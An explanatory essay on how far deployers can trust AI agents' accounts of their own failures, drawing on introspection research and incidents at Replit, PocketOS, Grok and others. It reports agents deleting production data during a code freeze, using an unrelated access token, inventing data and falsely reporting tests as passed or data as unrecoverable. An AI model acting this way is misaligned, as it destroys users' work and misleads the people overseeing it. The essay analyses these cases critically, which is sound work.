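# How much weight deployers should give an AI system's own assessment of its reliability

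## What a model's self-assessment is and when it counts as evidence

An AI system's self-assessment is anything the system outputs about itself, including what it did, why it did it, what it can do, how likely it is to fail, and whether anyone should use it for a given job. Engineers have used the term more narrowly. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a measure of confidence that accompanies each prediction, so that whoever acts on the prediction can weigh it. Language models have widened the idea because people can ask them any question and get an answer in ordinary language.

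The deployer, the person or organisation that puts a system to work and decides what it may do, needs such answers most. Often somebody questions an agent (a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or changing files) after it has done damage, and it gives a fluent answer within seconds. Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, questioned the coding agent that had wiped the company's production database in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar case from November 2026, in which William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questioned Claude after it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He later recovered the notes from Dropbox.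 Claude explained, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

The first four words of that sentence describe an event, which anyone with access to the folder can check. The rest gives a cause, but the folder contains no evidence for or against it, and it is not obvious what "carelessness" would be in a language model. How much a deployer can rely on either part depends on where the answer came from.

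### What a model can and cannot see of itself

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers in its network, set during training, and on the text that comes before it.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of books, code and web pages. In post-training, developers first continue training it on a much smaller set of example dialogues, then commonly adjust it toward the answers that human raters prefer. The raters compare texts but cannot check whether a statement about the model's inner workings is true, so their choices cannot favour a true statement over a merely plausible one.

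Šekrst traced disclaimers that begin "As an AI language model" through this process. For OLMo 2, a model whose developers published every stage of training, the phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the pretraining text and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues, which people selected. The disclaimer may well be true, but training would have produced it even if it were false. Šekrst's models are very small by commercial standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the counts will differ elsewhere, but the point about what raters can check does not depend on model size.

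Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, a kind of working memory separate from the training data. An agent's context window holds its instructions, the files it has opened, the commands it has run and their results, and its own earlier messages. While that transcript is still there, the model can reread it and report which files it deleted about as well as any careful reader could.

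An agent can lose the transcript of its work in ordinary use. When a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, outgrows the context window, the software replaces the conversation with a summary and reloads at most five of the files the agent had been using, as Anthropic's *context window* page explains. From then on the agent answers from the summary. If it gave part of the job to a subagent, which has its own context window, it received only the subagent's summary and a little metadata. Anthropic explains elsewhere in the same documentation that a new session starts with only standing instructions and any notes the model saved earlier. If a deployer opens a new session the next morning and asks the agent to account for the previous day's work, the model may answer even though it has no memory of that work.

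Even an intact session may be missing the reasoning that led to the fatal command. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but whether a model can use that reasoning later depends on the model and on what the surrounding software sends back to it. Anthropic's page *Preserved thinking* covers this.

Two other things are outside the context window. One is the rest of the software, such as what a credential permits, how the backups work, and which filters sit between the model and the user. The model has information about these only if a tool returns it as text or someone has written it into the instructions. Otherwise, the model will usually still answer, based on how similar software tends to work. The other is the model's own computation. The network carries out billions of arithmetic operations between reading the transcript and producing the next token, and none of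 them appears as text. Only experiments can settle whether a model can report anything about them.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an agent says, "I deleted the customer table because I mistook it for the test copy. It is unlikely to happen again, but you should restrict me to read-only access." This answer contains four claims, and no single check covers them all.

The agent's claim that it deleted the table is about what happened, so the log can settle it. The software around the model records each tool call as it occurs, whereas the model writes the report itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared logs with reports for 5,115 coding sessions by real developers and found that the agent's closing message referred on average to about one action in eleven. Much of that omission is harmless, since the typical session ran to 59 actions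 and readers don't need a sentence on each. More worryingly, one agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them, and another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository when the log contained no push. The further a session had strayed from the agent's stated plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. The study covered routine reports on coding work, not answers to angry questions, though the same model writes both.

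The second claim, that the agent mistook the table for the test copy, is about why it deleted the table. A log can cast doubt on such a claim, for instance if it shows that the agent had printed the word "production" a moment earlier, but establishing the claim requires an intervention. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) require a model's account of itself to match what the model does and to arise from the process it describes. They call the second property grounding, and they test for it by altering the network's internals and checking whether the behaviour and the account change together. Accuracy alone is not enough. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard type of network, because training taught it the phrase and not because it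 inspected itself. Few deployers can access a commercial model's internals, but they can run a cruder experiment by restoring the environment, changing the one thing the agent blamed (here, by giving the table an unmistakable name) and repeating the task many times. If the deletions continue at the same rate, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

"Unlikely to happen again" is a claim about a failure rate. The failed session is poor evidence of that rate because it shows one failure but not how many runs succeeded. Deployers can check the claim by counting failures over many runs of tasks like their own. This takes more runs than people tend to expect. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because the usual 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A new model version or a changed set of tools may make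 the old count obsolete.

The last claim is advice, and even a perfect account of the facts would not be enough to settle whether to follow it. Whether to restrict the agent depends on how much harm another deletion would do, what the deployer would lose by doing the work some other way, and how easily somebody could undo a mistake. The agent may have seen some of this in its instructions, but the deployer is the one who would know most of it. The deployer can check the advice by working out the consequences of following it and of ignoring it.

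### How far a statement should move the deployer

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly any of these claims counts as evidence. It is how many times more likely the agent is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the claim carries no information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after hearing it equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

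Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is unfit for a task, and the agent then says "do not use me for this". Suppose the agent would give this warning in 90% of the cases where it is unfit and 80% of the cases where it is fit, perhaps because its training favoured modest answers. The warning is then 1.125 times as likely when the agent is unfit as when it is fit (0.9 divided by 0.8). In a thousand such situations, the agent would warn in 90 of the 100 where it is unfit and in 720 of the 900 where it is fit. Only 90 of the 810 warnings would be correct, so the warning raises the probability that the agent is unfit from 10% to about 11%.

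Now suppose a second agent gives the warning in only 10% of the cases where it is fit. The ratio becomes 9. There are still 90 correct warnings but only 90 false ones, so the probability that the agent is unfit when it gives a warning rises to 50%. The absence of a warning also becomes stronger evidence of fitness, since it lowers the probability of unfitness to about 1%, compared with about 5% for the first agent.

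A model's warning that its answer may be wrong, however frank it sounds, is evidence of unreliability only if the model gives such warnings more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The conversation alone doesn't show whether it does. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* suggests that, because chatbots tend to be too sure of themselves, an admission of low confidence is a good sign that the answer is untrustworthy. But such admissions can be rare without being informative, since a model that hedged rarely and at random would be no more likely to hedge on a wrong answer than on a right one.

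The deployer also needs to know how another model would have answered in its place. To find out, the deployer can give the transcript and the question to a model that never touched the database and ask it to answer as though it had. If it gives the same diagnosis and the same warning, the original answer reflects what the transcript shows and how language models write at that point in such a conversation. The answer may still be right, because a good reader can find the mistake in a transcript, and much of what is true of AI systems in general is true of this one. But the deployer has then received an opinion that other readers of the transcript could have supplied, and no inside information.

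How much accuracy the deployer needs depends on the decision. If leaving an unfit agent at work would do four times as much harm as needlessly withdrawing a fit one, withdrawal is the better choice once the probability of unfitness passes 20%. The warning that raises the probability to 11% therefore doesn't change the decision, while the warning that raises it to 50% does. If leaving an unfit agent at work would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%, and the deployer should have withdrawn the agent at 10%, before asking it anything. Canal and colleagues conclude more generally that a system's confidence needs to be accurate mainly around the value at which the better choice changes.

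### Terms for testing self-assessments

Likelihood ratios have to come from experiments, and the people who run them share a small vocabulary.

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or figures, of being right or succeeding. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and success rate, so a perfectly calibrated model completes 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the degree to which a model gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. A model can have either property without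 the other. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always answers "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the deployer choose which tasks to give it.

*Introspection* is reporting an internal state because of that state, not by inferring it from general knowledge or visible text. Researchers disagree about how strict the definition should be. Under the "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a report qualifies if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could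 have read the same thermometer.

The sleeper lacks *privileged access*, meaning self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same records would not have. Song and colleagues add that the model's way of getting the information must be more reliable than any method that would take an outsider the same effort or less. This is the version that matters for deployers because, if a model has no privileged access, a second model reading the logs can do the same job and has no past conduct of its own to explain.

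A *generic baseline* is a prediction made from how AI systems in general behave, without consulting the model in question. If a model's forecast of its own failures is no better than that baseline, there was no point in asking the model. One way to check for this is to score a model's description of itself against the behaviour of other models and see whether it fits them equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls this test identity transfer.

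*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want or already believes. It is a particular risk after a failure, because the wording of the question usually reveals whom the questioner suspects. If an agent would accept blame whenever someone suggested it, its admission is almost no evidence of who was at fault.

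## Replit's agent and Grok in 2025: wrong answers about the systems around them

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. In August the chatbot Grok gave users several incompatible reasons for its brief suspension from X, the social network where it posts. These answers were about a backup feature and a platform's decision, not the models' inner workings.

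### The database that Replit's agent declared lost

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an agent, which writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it and posted about the experience as he went. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack.

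Before the agent deleted anything, Lemkin complained that it kept covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He had declared a freeze on all changes, and a file of standing instructions barred the agent from changing anything more without explicit permission. The agent carried on and wiped the production database, which held the app's live data. The set-up was partly at fault. In its own account, SaaStr concedes that Lemkin's side had not realised that the app's test and live versions shared a database, and adds that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

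According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent said yes when Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database without permission. It also listed the instructions it had broken, as the PocketOS agent would nine months later, and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion, so the agent was right about that.

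The agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. On 19 July, a day after he announced the deletion, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Accounts differ on who carried it out. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

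The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already contained the correct answer, describing a rollback that reverts database changes along with the code. The agent apparently could not consult that guide. Masad said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Replit announced in its list of product changes, *August 1, 2025* (2025), that the agent could now read the full documentation.

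The press repeated other details from the agent's messages, and some of these are also doubtful. The figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, appear in the agent's own confession, though they may well be right, since SaaStr later used them itself. The agent also said it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building with Replit for only nine days (the contact data may have been older than the app). When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, it answered 95. Nobody had defined the scale, so the score can't be checked. The agent also described the loss as permanent when it gave the score, but the loss took about a day to reverse.

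Lemkin's account is also unclear about what he had warned the agent against. He said he had told it eleven times in capitals "not to do this". SaaStr's account applies the warnings to code changes during the freeze, whereas in The Register the remark follows a description of a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had made up. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish the full exchange, so outsiders cannot determine what the warnings covered.

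The agent's exaggeration of the damage it had done could have led Lemkin to lose his data. SaaStr's account is that it "nearly prevented data recovery". A user who believes that no backup exists has no reason to look for one, and a false claim that data can't be recovered can become true if the user waits too long. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the company now keeps up to seven days of history for a production database on its Core plan and up to 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans, and a customer who downgrades from Pro to Core drops to seven. A Pro customer who believed the agent, downgraded to Core and started again from scratch might find in the second week that there was nothing left to restore.

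The false statement also spread. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the deletion, citing "the AI's own logs", which apparently meant the agent's chat messages. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, records "permanent data loss".

A deployer in Lemkin's position should have needed a great deal of persuading before giving up. Suppose that trying a rollback takes ten minutes and that rebuilding the lost work would take 100 hours. Trying is then worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 1 in 600. If the deployer started from even odds, the agent's "impossible" would justify giving up only if the agent were about 600 times as likely to say it when the rollback would fail as when it would work. An agent that has never seen the manual cannot be that reliable.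 (A rollback discards later changes, so it would be sensible to copy the current state first.)

### Grok's reasons for its own suspension

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, which Musk also owns. X suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025 and restored it within half an hour. Users then asked Grok why it had been suspended.

In some replies, Grok attributed its suspension from X to its own statements that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In others, it blamed a glitch that had led it to break X's rules on hate speech. Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* reports both explanations, along with replies in which Grok denied that X had ever suspended it and called users' screenshots fabricated. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found a French reply that cited posts about homicide rates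 by race and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reports. Some of these explanations could be true together, but the denial contradicts them all. Grok supported the denial by arguing that a suspended account could not reply, which is a good reason to think it was not suspended at the time but does not rule out an earlier suspension.

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to The Hill. He did not specify the error, and there was no official explanation, according to *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, a report by the news agency AFP. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down. The error could also have been an automatic filter's reaction to a post about Gaza, in which case one of Grok's reasons would be partly right. But the users who received that reason had no way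 to tell it from the wrong ones.

Unlike Replit's agent, which lacked the relevant documents, Grok could search for information. In July, xAI had traced an embarrassing failure to this ability. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quoted. In August, a search for the reason for Grok's suspension would mostly have turned up users' guesses and Grok's own earlier replies. In a later statement that The Hill quoted, Grok referred to what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts", so by then it was using its own guesses as a source.

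### The argument against asking

The journalist Benj Edwards cited both incidents in an August 2025 Ars Technica article, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*. A chatbot is a program that continues text in ways its training made likely, and it may have no information about other parts of the product, such as a separate moderation filter. Edwards argued that people ask chatbots about their mistakes because a chatbot's name and conversational manner suggest a person who was there, knows the system and can look back on what happened.

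This explains both cases fairly well. People who write about wiping a production database without a backup usually describe the loss as final, so a model without information about Replit's rollback is likely to do the same. People who lose their accounts on X tend to blame something they posted or mass reporting by opponents, and Grok gave those reasons too. Both answers were close to what the previous section called a generic baseline, though they were worded as inside knowledge.

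Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, had already made a stricter argument about explanations. When a user asks a model why it produced an output, the explanation comes from another run of the same model. If that run has no access to the facts about how the first output arose, such as the weights or the activity inside the network, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not ground the explanation any better. Sarkar concludes that these explanations are "outputs like any other" and calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

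One of Sarkar's examples closely resembles the Replit case. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Searching either database would have exposed the error, just as trying the rollback did for Lemkin.

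Sarkar's argument holds only if a model's account of itself is an output like any other, which only experiments on introspection can settle. The conclusion is also more favourable than Sarkar's title suggests. If the condition holds, a model's account of itself should be about as good as its other outputs on similar material, and models are good at summarising a log in front of them. Edwards's title is therefore too sweeping for questions that a record can answer. Sarkar allows for this, and counts citations that a user can follow and separate tools that check an output as true explanations, because they rest on something other than the model.

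### Agents that can look up the answer

An agent with access to the backup system can list the backups instead of guessing. The list is then the evidence, and the agent's message only points the deployer to it.

In November 2025, for example, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's whole D: drive when it was supposed to clear a project's temporary files. The agent went back through its logs and found the command responsible, which the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* gives as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. Anyone who knows the Windows command line can see that this deletes everything on the drive without asking for confirmation. A press report in the database attributes the wrong target to an error in parsing the file path, which is plausible, but the command alone does not prove it. The damage was not exaggerated in this case, since the user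 said that recovery had largely failed.

An agent may not use the facts available to it. In an undated post on Replit's user forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a customer described an agent that still assumed the test and live versions of an app shared one database, although the project's notes documented at length that they did not. After the customer objected, the agent cited the app's startup log, which showed the test version using a different database from the live one. It then said that it sometimes makes a plausible assumption instead of checking. This would describe the failure in Lemkin's case well, but it is another unverified explanation, and the agent gave it just after the customer had suggested that the agent had a bug.

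Information about a product can also go out of date. In July 2025 Replit's rollback covered the database as well as the code. Under the current terms in *Data recovery*, rolling back an app does not restore its production database, which has a separate restore function. The agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases was false at the time. It would now be true of production databases, but the conclusion that the data was lost would still be wrong. Even a model that recalled the 2025 documentation accurately would now give a customer the wrong instructions.

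Even a real query can mislead if it covers too little. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the infrastructure behind his online course platform. Grigorev checked Amazon's database console for backups and saw none, although the event log listed one from that night. He contacted Amazon support, which found a copy that the console did not show and restored it within 24 hours, with all 1,943,200 rows of one key table intact, according to BestHub's retelling. An agent that had queried the console and reported "no backups" would have reported the result honestly, even though the data was recoverable.

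Agents now have more tools than Replit's had in July 2025, so instead of asking "Can this be restored?", a deployer can often tell the agent to list the backups and show the command and its raw output. Reading that output in the tool log is safer than relying on the agent's message, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent reporting success on tests it had never run. If the log contains no query, the agent has answered without checking the backups, which is the kind of answer Lemkin got. Searching more public posts would not have helped Grok answer its users' question, because the answer was in X's internal records. Without access to those records, Grok could only have replied accurately by saying it did not know.

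A deployer can test a listed backup by restoring it to a separate copy. An empty list is weaker evidence, so before accepting it the deployer should read the vendor's current documentation and ask its support staff, as Grigorev did.

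## The PocketOS database deletion: what the agent's confession left out

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done so and published the answer on X the next day as a confession. Most of the facts in the answer were right, but the agent wrote only about its own failings and left out one of the most important, that it had used an access token from a file unrelated to its task.

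### How the database disappeared and came back

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that PocketOS was using the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

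The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Jacobs at TechSpot reported the three months of data as permanently lost, but Railway had recovered it by Sunday. Crane said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data back within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything, and an old part of Railway's interface that deleted data without delay. ABC News, which published Leib's article, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no reply from either.

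The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to be cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot. Railway has independently confirmed the most important ones. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. It also says that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step toward fixing something else. This part probably comes from Crane's post, because Railway's servers would have received only a valid request with no reason attached.

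### The confession, claim by claim

The agent began its answer with a rule against guessing, in capitals, and wrote that it had broken the rule. The table below sorts the agent's main claims by the evidence that could confirm or refute them.

| What the agent wrote | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | What happened | Crane's instructions and the log of commands already showed this |
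| Its rules forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them | Checkable fact | The text of its instructions |
| It did not check the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation | What happened | The session log, which would show any such step |
| Deleting a database volume is irreversible | Checkable fact | Railway's records; the data came back two days later |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Why | Nothing in the published record |
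| It was trying to "fix" the credential mismatch | Why | The order of events fits but does not prove it |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Why | Nothing in the published record |
| It should have asked first or found a safer solution | What to do | The deployer's own judgement |

The rule the agent quoted in its confession covers "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as overwriting a shared history. Git is the program that developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a volume at Railway, the cloud provider, does not involve a git command, so the agent had not broken this rule as written. It extended the rule by analogy, arguing that deleting a volume was far worse. Crane then told his readers that the agent had admitted to violating every safety rule it was given. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described the rule as a safeguard against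 destructive actions in general and did not mention git. A deployer who reads the confession as an admission of disobedience could miss that the quoted rule did not cover actions at the cloud provider.

The agent was also wrong, or at least too sweeping, when it called the deletion irreversible, as Replit's agent had been nine months earlier. Abdelwahab confirms that customers could not undo a deletion made through this interface. Railway could still recover the data, but the agent could not have known this from its session.

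A log could show that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but the model might have deleted the volume even if it had read the relevant page. Repeat runs with that page supplied would have tested this, but Crane's post reports none.

The agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID, which leaves open whether they did. If they shared a volume, PocketOS needed to give each its own storage. If they did not, the agent had picked up the ID of a production volume while working on staging, and PocketOS needed to keep production out of the agent's reach. The project's settings at Railway would show which was the case.

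The agent's statement "I guessed" is harder to check. It implies that before the deletion the agent had assumed something about which environment the request would affect. The log would look the same if the agent had not considered environments at all. Crane does not quote any reasoning the agent wrote before it sent the request. Such reasoning would be better evidence than the confession, because Crane's question could not have influenced it.

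The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the incident for software developers, rejects the confession altogether. It argues, much as Sarkar did, that a language model cannot explain its reasoning, and adds that the agent could list the rules only because they were in its context window. The list can still be accurate, but the objection is stronger against the agent's claims about guessing and not understanding, because the context window may contain nothing to support them.

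### The token, the missing delay and the backups

The confession, as Crane published it, doesn't mention the token, Railway's lack of a confirmation step, or what happened to the backups. Leaving out the token is surprising even in an account limited to the agent's own conduct, because the agent had searched for a credential and used it for something other than its intended purpose.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says that every Railway token gives access to everything, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS had the broadest kind. The Daily WTF created a project token and found that even the narrowest could do anything within its environment, including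 deleting volumes. A token limited to staging would therefore have protected the production database, but one for managing production domains would not, because it could also have deleted production volumes. Keeping the token out of any file the agent could read would have been safer.

Railway's website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one by text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, since most cloud providers treat a valid credential as enough proof that the caller intends the action. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to its API, a change that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. This seems the better remedy for routine automation, because scripts can still run unattended and a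 person has two days to notice a mistake.

Crane says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Either way, Crane could not see the backups on Saturday, so he could not restore PocketOS from them. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

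All of these faults would have mattered even without an AI model. If a badly written maintenance script had sent the same request with the same token and volume ID, Railway would have accepted it and deleted the same data.

### Sorting the causes

A framework published eight months before the incident helps to put the confession in its place. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to working conditions and management. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

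- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, including how the user defined the task, what the tools permitted and what information was available.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly.

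Cognitive errors are the last step before the harm, and the other factors lead to them. Ezell and colleagues define these errors as visible flaws in what an agent does, and use them to suggest hypotheses without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. On this reading, "I guessed" suggests the hypothesis that the agent drew a conclusion from too little information. An investigator can test this by giving the agent more information.

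Nearly everything in the PocketOS confession belongs under cognitive errors. The token is a contextual factor, since the framework specifically lists giving an agent more access than its task needs. The instruction that covered only git is a system factor. So is the failure of Cursor's safeguards, which, according to Cursor's documentation, can stop commands that would destroy a production environment. Crane presents this failure as a broken promise, but he doesn't say whether PocketOS allowed Cursor to run commands without approval. The Daily WTF suspects that the company had turned approvals off, but its argument is about the connectors Cursor uses to call outside services, and the agent here sent an ordinary web request from the command line.

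Ezell and colleagues also list the records that investigators need. These include:

- the full activity log, with instructions, outside information, any written reasoning, actions and times;
- the exact versions and settings of the model and the surrounding software;
- for each tool, what it allowed, what state it was in before and after, and how the agent gained access to it.

The last item would have led an investigator to the token. The version matters because the model running may not be the one the user chose. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a 2026 case in which Anthropic's safety software had switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed to it. An agent asked to explain its actions might have no record of such a switch. Deployers should also save the records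 promptly, because Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default in 2025.

### What the confession drew attention to

Mallett's article shows how a confession can draw attention away from the rest of an incident. Its headline and opening say that the agent apologised, but the text Crane published contains no apology. The article does not mention the token, Railway or the backups, so a business owner would learn from it that agents make mistakes and safeguards are important, but not which safeguard was missing.

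Crane's own post is much better on this point. He put the confession near the top, but devoted more space to Railway's design than to anything the agent wrote, and argued that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". His summary nevertheless names a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup architecture, with no separate entry for PocketOS. The Daily WTF supplies one. PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and relied on one company for both its data and its recent backups. The Daily WTF also infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS had once made independent backups and then stopped, which is plausible, though Crane doesn't say so. (It further accuses PocketOS of putting the token in its shared code, but Crane and Railway say only that it was in a file on disk.)

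These were the faults that PocketOS was best placed to fix. Crane could not retrain Claude or redesign Railway, but he could move a token and schedule a nightly backup to another provider. Neither step appears in the confession. A deployer who had only the confession to go on would naturally add an instruction to verify first, but the agent already had an instruction never to guess.

A confession can still save an investigator time. The PocketOS agent pointed to Railway's documentation on volumes, and Crane found the warning about backups in Railway's documentation. In a December 2025 case that Willison quotes, a user whose files had disappeared showed Claude the log of a Claude Code session. Claude found a deletion command that listed three project folders and then `~/`, the user's entire home directory. Claude was reading another session's log, but anyone who knows the notation can confirm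 its diagnosis by reading the command.

### Later apologies

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. He had asked it to rebuild a test copy and leave the originals alone, and ten earlier repair jobs had gone well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. The log listed 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of them from the old copy. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the loss.

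According to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), once the script had finished, the agent told the developer, Craig, to stop and read its message, and added "I broke something". This message doesn't give a cause. The explanation involving junctions comes from Craig's own analysis. His avoidable mistake was having no up-to-date copy of the project elsewhere, and the script had also damaged the local version history that might have helped him recover it.

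Claude's message to William Baude, the law professor whose files it deleted on 4 November 2026, was more emotional. According to Tom's Hardware, it began "You're right to be angry" and blamed the deletion on carelessness. Baude had asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) lists three possible causes: a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than anyone intended. Nobody has disclosed which model or interface Baude used, so outsiders cannot tell which cause is correct. Claude's explanation does not settle it either, because "carelessness" could describe the first or the third and would divert attention from the second. Baude recovered his files because Dropbox keeps earlier versions where Claude could not delete them.

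Other apologies have ranged from two words to intense self-reproach. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes one that read "Sorry, typo". This gives a cause, which the developer can check by looking for a mistyped path in the command. An agent in Google's Antigravity professed "infinite shame, regret, and guilt" after wiping a user's C: drive, according to *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum. The same message gave the faulty command and urged the user to stop using the computer, which was sound advice because continued use can overwrite deleted files that recovery software might still find.

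The emotional tone of the agents' messages was a poor guide to the damage. Baude got everything back and received an admission of carelessness, while the September developer, who had no current copy elsewhere, received the plainer message. These are only a few cases, and reporters probably chose some of them for their quotable apologies. The user's wording may also have affected the reply. Claude apparently wrote "You're right to be angry" to an angry user, whereas the September agent seems to have reported the damage before its user noticed it.

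## How questioning and blame change a model's account of its failure

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe an agent that gave two accounts of one failure. In an unsolicited message, it reported a technical problem. When the laboratory's lead investigator questioned it, it confessed to breaking policy. A deployer who questions an agent after an incident needs to know how much the questioning influenced the answer.

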